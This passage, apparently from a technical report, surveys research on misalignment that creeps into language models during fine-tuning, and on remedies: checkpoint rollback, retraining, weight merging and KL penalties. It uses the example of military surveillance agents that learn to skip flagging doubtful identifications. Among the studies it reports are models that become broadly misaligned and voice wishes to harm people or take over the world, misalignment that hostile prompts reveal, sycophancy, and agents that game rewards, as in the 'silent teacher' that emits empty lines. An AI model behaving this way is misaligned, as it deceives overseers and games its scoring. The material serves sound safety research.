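The restored version had not been strictly vetted for sycophancy either, since it had never had to pass a launch test for it. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company returned to that version because its behaviour in use had been more balanced. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds for blocking future releases.

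### How much skill an earlier checkpoint keeps

Schreiber and Goldstein measured what an operator gives up by going back to an earlier checkpoint. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task also makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and other researchers first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The trained model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing like that.

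The new experiments covered GPT-4o and 12 openly available models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code. They repeated nearly every run with a different random seed, which changes chance details of the training. To measure conduct, they had each model finish 240 neutral sentences three times each, including one about what it would do after a betrayal. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 0 to 10. They counted a run as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

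Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three others in one run. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the latest checkpoint at which the difference was not yet significant and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
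| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

The average is 93%. In these runs the models mostly learned the task first and became broadly misaligned later, so stopping early sacrificed little task performance. But a fixed stopping point would be unreliable. In the two runs of Qwen3-235B, which used the same data, the last safe step was 24 in one and 12 in the other. An operator therefore has to test the checkpoints of each run and can't reuse a step number that worked before.

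"Safe" also has a limited meaning here. A checkpoint passed if the researchers could not detect a significant difference between it and a model trained on secure code, so a small difference could remain. Training on secure code can itself worsen conduct slightly, and this comparison would not count damage that both kinds of training cause.

The results for truthfulness were similar overall, but the failures were clearer. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, 13 runs got significantly worse. Stopping early avoided this in 11 of them and kept 99% of the task gains on average. It didn't help in the other two, because one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had become less truthful after learning 5.9% of the task, and one copy of Llama-3.1-70B had become less truthful before making any measurable progress.

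Reckless medical advice was an even harder case. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models to give it, and all 12 became misaligned. None had a safe checkpoint after 90% of the training progress. On average, the last safe checkpoint came at 38.6%, and one model had none. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the medical task and the conduct they were testing. A model that learns to endanger patients is already learning to disregard people's safety, whereas writing insecure code is less related to most of the test questions.

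If the armed force's agents first learn to sort reports well and only later stop flagging doubtful identifications, an earlier checkpoint may keep nearly all of the skill. But if they work faster because they have stopped flagging, the skill and the habit will have developed together, and no checkpoint will have one without the other. Elcock and colleagues likewise found that drift can be present by the time a model has learned its task.

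A checkpoint that behaves well in ordinary tests may still have a habit that unusual instructions can bring out. Schreiber and Goldstein told two of their early-stopped models to be malicious or evil. Stopping early seems to have prevented the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B. Under the "evil" instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to the copy trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained copy (74%). Under several hostile instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained copy (52–53%) and about twice as often as the copy trained on secure code (21–27%).

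Looking inside a model may reveal some of what such tests miss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest in text quoting morally questionable characters. This activity grew noticeably when only 5% of the training data was harmful, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. If two checkpoints both pass, an operator could choose the one with less of this activity. However, the researchers knew which kind of misconduct they were looking for, and an operator may not.

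Customers who train a company's model through an online service often can't choose a checkpoint. OpenAI's service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final version of GPT-4o. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the default. This eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A lower learning rate is a useful precaution for the next training run, but it can't help an operator whose model has already drifted.

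### Retraining the drifted model instead

The alternative to a rollback is to train the current weights further on examples of good conduct, in the hope that the model will lose the bad habit and keep its new skills.

Shao and colleagues tried this on a model that had trained itself with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results, while a program checks the answers. All four models they tested became less safe. The smaller general-purpose model, which has 7 billion weights, had given safe responses to 64.0% of 400 harmful requests, and this share fell to 59.5%. It rose to 62.75% after the researchers trained the model on 1,000 pairs of responses in which one was safer than the other.

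They judged this insufficient because the model did not get back to where it had started. But the safety training recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points lost, or about 72%. The repaired model responded safely to 251 of the 400 requests, compared with 256 for the original. A difference of five is too small to show much about how the two would compare on other requests.

Rolling back to the start would have recovered all 4.5 points, but it would also have erased the gains from self-training, which had raised this model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 64.8% to 74.4% and on a coding test from 17.5% to 25.3%. For this model, retraining looks like the better option to try first, although a full comparison would also need the repaired model's scores in mathematics and coding.

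Self-training raised the coding test score of a coding model of the same size from 19.9% to 31.7%, but the rate at which it refused to write malicious software fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. An operator who cared about refusing malicious requests would have a stronger reason to roll this model back.

Removing bad examples from the training data would not have prevented the decline, because Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that the coding model had generated for itself. Training on ordinary coding work can apparently weaken a model's refusals. When the researchers trained a fresh copy to imitate the correct solutions, its safe rate on the 400 requests was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original self-training and 70.5% before self-training.

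Wang and colleagues had much more success with retraining. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to lower its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

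The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misconduct became less common, but some kinds were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. The copy retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code did. Training on unrelated good examples may suppress the wider misconduct but leave much of the original habit in place. Wang and colleagues cautioned that their result applies to this kind of misalignment and that other kinds may be harder to reverse.

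Rao and colleagues have since questioned how quick such repairs are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model a second time. They concluded that both misalignment and realignment depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

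This finding comes from a single model and different data from Wang and colleagues', so it doesn't overturn their result, but it gives operators a reason to check that their good and bad examples are alike in length and style before they trust a fast recovery. Other researchers report fuller repairs with more targeted methods. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes retraining that aims to make safety training hold throughout a response, and reports that this method fully or almost fully restored the safety of models damaged by task training while preserving their general abilities.

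Rolling back to the vetted checkpoint restores a model that has already passed the operator's tests, whereas retraining by any method produces a new model that has yet to pass them. When the drift is dangerous and its cause is still unclear, an armed force could roll back first so that the agents are safe to use while it tries to repair a copy of the drifted model.

### Averaging old and new weights

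Rollback doesn't have to be all or nothing. An operator can also mix the weights of the vetted checkpoint with those of the current model:

mixed weight = (1 − a) × vetted weight + a × current weight

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives a full rollback, and setting it to 1 leaves the current model unchanged. If a weight was 0.80 in the vetted checkpoint and is 1.00 now, setting *a* to 0.5 gives 0.90. The operator applies the same formula to every weight, tries several values of *a*, and tests each model for skill and conduct.

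*AlignMerge* (2025) cites earlier research showing that models trained from the same starting point often lie in the same region of good solutions, so models with weights between theirs also perform well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Bhardwaj and others in which combining weights reversed safety losses caused by task training.

But older weights aren't always safer. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed the weights of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with those of earlier versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, in order to match the models' confidence more closely to their accuracy. As the share of older weights increased, scores on a test of toxic language got worse, then levelled off around those of the older versions, at roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge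 hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Because the toxicity scores levelled off before the mixture was all old weights, an operator can't assume that a half-and-half mixture will behave halfway between the two models.

Mixing can also go wrong when both models seem safe. *AlignMerge* describes experiments by Hammoud and others in which common ways of combining individually safe models produced badly misaligned ones. They also found that one misaligned model could dominate how the mixture behaved while barely changing the mixture's scores on ordinary tasks. An operator who checked only the agents' task performance would miss the misalignment.

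More selective methods try to restore only the parts of a model that need it. SafeMerge, by Djuhera and others, compares the changes in each layer with those in a safe reference model, and restores only the layers whose changes point in a different direction. According to *AlignMerge*, this consistently reduced harmful responses in versions of Llama-2 and Qwen with almost no loss of usefulness. *EnchTable* (2025) instead adds a "safety vector", a set of weight changes associated with safe conduct, to a model trained for a task, and scales the vector down where it would interfere with what the model learned.

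*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) automates the repair for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for a particular job. A separate network learns from pairs of unsafe and safe adapters to convert unsafe ones into safe ones. It can then correct a new adapter without the data that produced it. A second component sets how much to mix the corrected adapter with a safe reference. The method could help an operator who no longer has the records of a deployment, provided the new drift resembles the drift in the training pairs.

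Every mixture is a new set of weights, so it needs the same vetting as a retrained model, even if the operator made it from two approved models.

### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback can't remove a flaw that was already present in every saved checkpoint. In tests involving risks such as phishing, Shao and colleagues' computer-using agent completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before it trained itself and 55.3% afterwards. A full rollback would still leave the agent acting unsafely in about two cases out of five. It would also lose most of what the agent had learned about using software, including a rise from 13.0% to 40.5% in its success rate on tasks in one code editor.

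An older flaw is also hard to find by comparing checkpoints, because it is present in all of them. The operator would need a test for that specific behaviour and a standard that does not come from the model's own past. If all the checkpoints fail, the operator can only repair or replace the model.

A rollback restores only the weights, so a model taken back from week 17 to week 11 may still read notes from week 17, including some written by the drifted version. Operators can prepare by saving the weights, memory, tools and workflow together under one date. They can then restore the whole set, or restore only the weights and review the newer notes before the agents use them.

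Retraining on old logs can gradually undo a rollback. Suppose the armed force restores the checkpoint from week 11 but keeps the records of weeks 12 to 17, when its agents left doubtful identifications unflagged and their reports went through without rework. If the next round of retraining uses those records, the restored model may learn the same habit. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research by Cloud and others showing that misalignment can pass from one model to another that trains on its output.

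The force should keep these logs so investigators can work out what went wrong, but hold them out of training until someone has corrected the scoring and reviewed the examples. Even then, it would have to test the model again soon after retraining resumed, because the Absolute Zero experiments showed that a model can become less safe by learning from work in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

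## Penalising divergence from a reference policy

A KL penalty tries to limit drift during training, rather than undoing it afterwards as a rollback does. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems trained on human feedback use a KL penalty. Developers rely on it mainly to stop a model from producing nonsense that scores highly, such as repeated text or sudden switches of language. An armed force could also use it to preserve its agents' conduct, by making the vetted checkpoint the reference policy and applying the penalty every time it retrained them.

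### The objective and its solution

Let x be a situation, such as a surveillance report to sort, and y a possible response. The model in training gives that response a probability π(y|x), the reference gives it π_ref(y|x), and the scoring gives it a reward r(x,y). Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where the divergence for each situation is

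KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y|x) × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and log means the natural logarithm.

This problem has an exact solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way of finding a maximum under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities of all responses to x must add up to 1. At the maximum, a tiny shift in the probability of any response brings no further gain, so for every y

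r(x,y) − β × (log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier. Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β + a constant

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the best policy:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers leave it out and write π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β). Lambert reaches the same formula by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. This divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well as π\*.

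The trained model multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore be strict under one scoring system and lax under another.

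In practice, training only approximates this solution. There are too many possible responses to list, so training samples some and adjusts the model's weights in small steps. Zhao uses the formula to explain what the penalty does, not to compute the new model.

### A shortcut and a skill with the same numbers

Suppose the vetted agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of doubtful identifications, passing the report on without a flag. Flagged reports come back for rework, so the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and the proper procedure earns 0. The odds of the shortcut start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/β).

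| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds | How often the trained model takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 to 99 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 to 99 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 to 99 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 22,026 to 99 | 99.6% |

When β = 0.2, a model that takes the shortcut only 1% of the time gets a reward of 0.01 and no penalty. If it always takes the shortcut, its reward is 1, but the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.92 and only 0.08 is left. At 60%, the reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18, more than either extreme. The table also shows that the model's behaviour can change sharply with β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 leaves the shortcut rare, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the model take it almost every time.

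Now suppose the 1% response is a useful new skill, such as comparing the identification with an older photograph of the same place, and that it earns 1 while the usual procedure earns 0. Every number in the table stays the same. A β of 1 limits the skill to 2.7%, just as it limited the shortcut, and a β of 0.1 prevents neither. The penalty doesn't distinguish drift from learning, because the formula contains only the reference's probabilities and the reward.

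Better scoring can make the photograph check more common and the shortcut rarer. Suppose an agent uses the shortcut 1% of the time, the photograph check 1% of the time and the usual procedure otherwise. If the force notices the shortcut and gives it a reward of −1, then at β = 0.2 the photograph check rises to about 60% of cases and the shortcut falls to about 3 in 100,000. The divergence penalty is most useful against scoring faults that nobody has noticed yet.

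The penalty also restricts new behaviour the most. If the reference used the photograph only once in a million cases, a β of 0.1 would raise that to just 2%, although the same β lets a 1% shortcut rise to almost 100%. A bad habit that the model already shows occasionally can therefore grow more easily than a good one it has hardly ever tried.

### The two directions of KL and how training estimates them

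KL divergence isn't symmetric. The penalty above uses KL(π‖π_ref), often called reverse KL, which averages over the current model's responses, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses. The two can give different values when a model changes how often it adds a warning to its reports.

| Change from reference to current model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings fall from 10% to 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
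| Warnings rise from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises adding a behaviour that the reference almost never shows, but only lightly penalises dropping one that it shows occasionally. If the warnings stopped altogether, reverse KL would be only 0.11, while forward KL would be infinite. An armed force that depends on an occasional precaution should therefore not expect the usual penalty to preserve it. Reverse KL better protects a precaution that the reference nearly always takes. If the vetted agent flags 99% of doubtful identifications, leaving one unflagged is the rare behaviour, so reverse KL penalises it heavily.

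There are too many possible responses to compute the divergence exactly, so it is estimated from samples during training. In the procedure Lambert describes, the current model generates a response, and then both models compute the probability of each token in it. The estimate is the logarithm of the current model's probability for the whole response minus the logarithm of the reference's. If the current model gave the response a probability of 0.02 and the reference gave it 0.005, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.14 off the score. A single estimate is negative when the current model gives the response a lower probability than the reference does, but the average over many responses approaches the true divergence.

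Supervised fine-tuning does not sample responses from the model, so Elcock and colleagues compared the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in the example answers. They then added β times the divergence between these probabilities to the training error.

With either method, the comparison covers only the situations that appear in training. If a week's data contains no doubtful identifications, the penalty doesn't directly preserve how the agent handles them. A change confined to rare cases also barely affects the average divergence. Engineers watch that average because, as Lambert notes, a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. However, a small value doesn't rule out a serious change in a few reports.

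### How much drift the penalty prevents

The broadest measurements come from Elcock and colleagues. Their four models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. Besides the supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, the researchers trained copies of the same models by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. The 15 aspects of conduct covered:

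- refusal of harmful requests, including disguised ones
- truthfulness and hallucination
- consistency of stated views, and sycophancy
- toxic language and social bias
- acceptance of correction, claims about itself, and preferences about power, survival, short-term reward and cooperation with other AI systems
- obedience to explicit instructions

Drift here is the average size of the change in these scores, in percentage points, so an improvement counts as much as a decline. Supervised fine-tuning produced an average drift of 4.96 points, and reinforcement learning produced 1.53. There were 60 scores, 15 for each model. After supervised fine-tuning, 18 shifted, by as much as 26 points, and 32 stayed equivalent to the original within a margin of 5 points. After reinforcement learning, only three shifted and 47 stayed equivalent. The remaining scores were too uncertain to classify.

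All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes but also hallucinated more.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the reinforcement learning runs already included a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) and used a learning rate between a quarter and a half of the one for supervised fine-tuning. Smaller steps may account for part of the difference. The comparison also includes only one run for each combination of model, method and task.

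Checkpoints saved during training show different patterns of drift. Under supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score was already 7.39 points below the original at the first checkpoint tested, and it ended 11.83 points below. Sycophancy got worse early in one case and then partly recovered. However, the models' internals kept moving further from the original even while behaviour improved, so a recovered score did not mean the model had returned to its earlier state. Under reinforcement learning, most scores stayed near their starting values throughout.

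The researchers then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They split the aspects of conduct more finely, giving 112 scores across the two models and two tasks.

| β | Average drift, in percentage points | Scores shifted | Scores equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
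| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the drift, but the weakest made little difference. Some individual scores moved back and forth as β rose instead of steadily approaching the original.

The penalty also undid some of the improvements from supervised fine-tuning, because a larger β pulled the model back toward its starting point, shrinking good and bad changes alike. A smaller drift figure therefore means only that the model behaves more like the reference, not that it behaves better.

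Changes inside the models followed a similar pattern. The researchers measured how far apart a model's internal activity was for opposite kinds of behaviour, such as refusing and complying. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the separation for refusal shrank to 87% of its original size with β at 0.05, but only to 92% with a stronger penalty. Across all the trained models, the absolute correlations between changes in these separations and changes in conduct ranged from 0.57 for cooperation with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The penalty thus seems to preserve some of the internal activity behind the model's answers as well as the answers themselves.

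These comparisons of β concern conduct. To find out how much the penalty reduces the model's skill, an operator needs experiments that also measure how much of the new task the model learned.

### What the penalty costs in new skill

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a KL penalty could stop training on narrow harmful data from causing general misconduct. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with and without a penalty of 0.1. Another model then judged Qwen's answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the field it had been trained on.

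| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without and with the penalty | Misaligned answers in the trained field, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0%, 0.4% | 51.6%, 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3%, 2.2% | 22.7%, 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8%, 1.6% | 51.7%, 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3%, 2.0% | 16.8%, 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misconduct in every case, but only 31–62% of the habit that the data taught directly. Even with the penalty, the model trained on harmful medical advice gave misaligned medical answers more than a third of the time. If an armed force retrains its agents on logs full of unflagged identifications, the penalty may stop the habit of leaving identifications unflagged from spreading to other conduct, but much of the habit may remain.

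Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalty on harmless tasks, where any loss of learning is undesirable, and found that the results depended heavily on the task.

| New task | Before training | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with the symbols' meanings swapped, three levels | 0–1% | 30.0–37.7% | 0–1% |
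| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalised model learned nothing of the swapped algebra, in which a plus sign might stand for another operation, so its retention was zero. In school mathematics, taught to a smaller model with 3 billion weights, the penalised model kept 21.3 of the 24.3 points that ordinary training gained, or 88%. In Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty even helped, and repeat runs with different random seeds confirmed this.

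The formula for the best policy suggests why. A model that has always read a plus sign as addition gives the swapped answer almost no probability, so the penalty for learning it is very large. In the Faroese test, the answer is a phrase from a passage the model is given, so the reference model may give the right words a much higher probability. For the planning agents, learning that one more road floods is probably a small change. Learning that a familiar report code now means the opposite would be more like the swapped algebra, and a strong penalty could prevent it. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how often practical tasks are like this.

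An alternative tested in the same study worked better overall. Adding carefully chosen examples of ordinary good answers, equal to 5% of the training data, reduced general misconduct by about 94%, and the model still learned the swapped algebra.

A penalty also has to stay on. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed general misalignment, but a small amount of further training without it let the misalignment spread. This is a reason to be cautious about schedules that relax the penalty over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines one such schedule as a defence against traits that a model picks up from another model's output. The penalty's timing and strength affect both how well the model learns the task and how well the training suppresses the trait. If an operator uses a fading penalty, the last checkpoints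 need the closest testing, because the penalty is weakest when they are produced.

### Why models drift less when they learn from their own output

Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They made dozens of versions with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They then tested older abilities, which for the language model included truthfulness, instruction following, general knowledge and programming. At similar skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all of their older abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal.

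The researchers trace the difference to the source of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own attempts, known as on-policy data. For example, a model might solve a problem with method A 30% of the time, solve it with method B 10% of the time and fail otherwise. Rewarding its correct attempts pushes it toward using A 75% of the time and B 25%, which keeps the ratio between them and removes the failures. The reverse KL from the starting model is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Learning from a teacher who always used method B would raise the divergence to log 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher used a method that the model had tried only once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be about 6.9. In all three cases the trained model solves the problem every time, but it changes least when it practises on its own attempts.

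Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised case. When each answer is either right or wrong, this kind of training converges on whichever fully successful policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Neural networks don't meet all of the proof's conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, against 34–58% for various measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, divergence explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting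 than reinforcement learning did. An operator could therefore use divergence on new work as an early warning that a model is losing older abilities, without testing each one.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage with other models and tasks. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on the others, including two safety tests. The table gives their results in percentage points; a negative loss means the other scores improved on average.

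| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain, loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
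| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task more than reinforcement learning did in three of the six cases, but reinforcement learning did far less damage to performance on other tasks. The reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty of 0.05. Removing it left the balance of gains and losses much the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In most of these experiments, then, training on the model's own output limited the damage, and the penalty added little.

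Chen and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about how well divergence predicts forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, with a divergence of 39.3, when it learned from its own earlier answers. When it learned from a bigger model's answers, it lost only 28.9 points despite a larger divergence of 48.4. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools very different tasks, since divergences on the arithmetic puzzles ran into the hundreds while some on general knowledge were below 10. Within each task, reinforcement learning still had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence seems good enough to separate large changes from small ones, but not to rank two models that have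 both changed a lot.

Training on a model's recent answers protects against forgetting better than training on its old ones. Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a great deal when trained on correct answers that the original version had produced before training began. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they collected new answers from the current version at the start of each pass through the data, even though the method was still supervised fine-tuning. An armed force that retrains its agents every week should therefore prefer last week's work by the same agents to an archive from earlier versions or a different model.

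Training a model on its own output can even improve its performance in a changed setting. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and others in which models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions. On a test that used left and right instead, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

None of this protects a model from a habit that the scoring rewards. Reinforcement learning favours the policy closest to the starting one among those that earn full reward. In the example of the doubtful identifications, only the shortcut earns full reward, so without a penalty, training would push the agent to take it every time, however well training preserved the agent's other abilities. Cursor's coding model learned its invalid tool calls through reinforcement learning on its own sessions. A KL penalty can hold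 such a habit at 60% or 3%, depending on β, but someone still has to notice the habit and change the scoring.

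## When the reference policy fails or moves

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy. That protects good conduct only if the reference would behave well in whatever situations come up, and only while the reference stays the same. Theorists have found ways for a model to stay close to a good reference and still behave badly. Some developers now move the reference during training, and others have dropped the penalty.

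### Close to an imitation, far from the original

Most reference policies are language models trained to imitate text. An armed force might train one on the work of analysts it trusts, then use the penalty to keep its agents close to that model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents can stay close to such a model without acting like the people it imitates.

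The counterexample needs only two possible actions, flagging a doubtful identification or leaving it unflagged. Suppose the analysts always flag it. The reference model learned from a limited set of examples that didn't completely rule out leaving it unflagged, so it does that 1% of the time, and so does the agent in training.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Agent from reference model | 0 |
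| Analysts from reference model | 0.01 |
| Agent from analysts | Infinite |

Imitation training keeps the analysts' divergence from the reference small, and the KL penalty keeps the agent's small. Neither limits the agent's divergence from the analysts, which is infinite here because the agent sometimes does something they never do. A reward for the shortcut can multiply even a 1% error. In the earlier example, with β at 0.2, that error grew to 60%.

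A vetted checkpoint has a similar weakness. It has passed tests in the situations its testers thought of, but in other situations it may still assign some probability to conduct they would never accept.

### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised imitator that reasons as carefully as possible. It considers every computer program that could have produced the analysts' past actions. Short programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. The imitator then predicts the analysts' next action by averaging the programs' predictions, giving more weight to those that fit the record. The argument runs as follows:

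1. Choose an event that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the first report from a new type of drone.
2. Take any program that predicts the analysts. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The variant needs some extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for a plan that reaches a target score. Call the extra length Δ bits.
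4. The variant therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original program's weight. Both have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
5. After the event, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight supports the high-reward plan. An agent that follows this plan diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

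If Δ were 20, the plan would have about a millionth of the weight, and the total KL divergence would be at most about 14 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A limit above that would allow the plan even if the analysts would never have followed it.

More data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A war would also produce many new situations, in which an armed force would especially want its agents to keep their good habits.

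The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a modest divergence, but not that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from harmful behaviour and the agent is capable enough to discover it. Real language models also resemble the idealised imitator only loosely.

Switching to total variation distance, another common measure of difference, would not help. Cohen and colleagues showed that if developers limit this measure, which adds up the differences between probabilities, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

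### The silent teacher

To look for this effect in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy.

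The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty because a weak one stopped mattering once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They instead gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token transcript.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long exchange of empty lines scored well. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to start this pattern. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it produced the same pattern less reliably.

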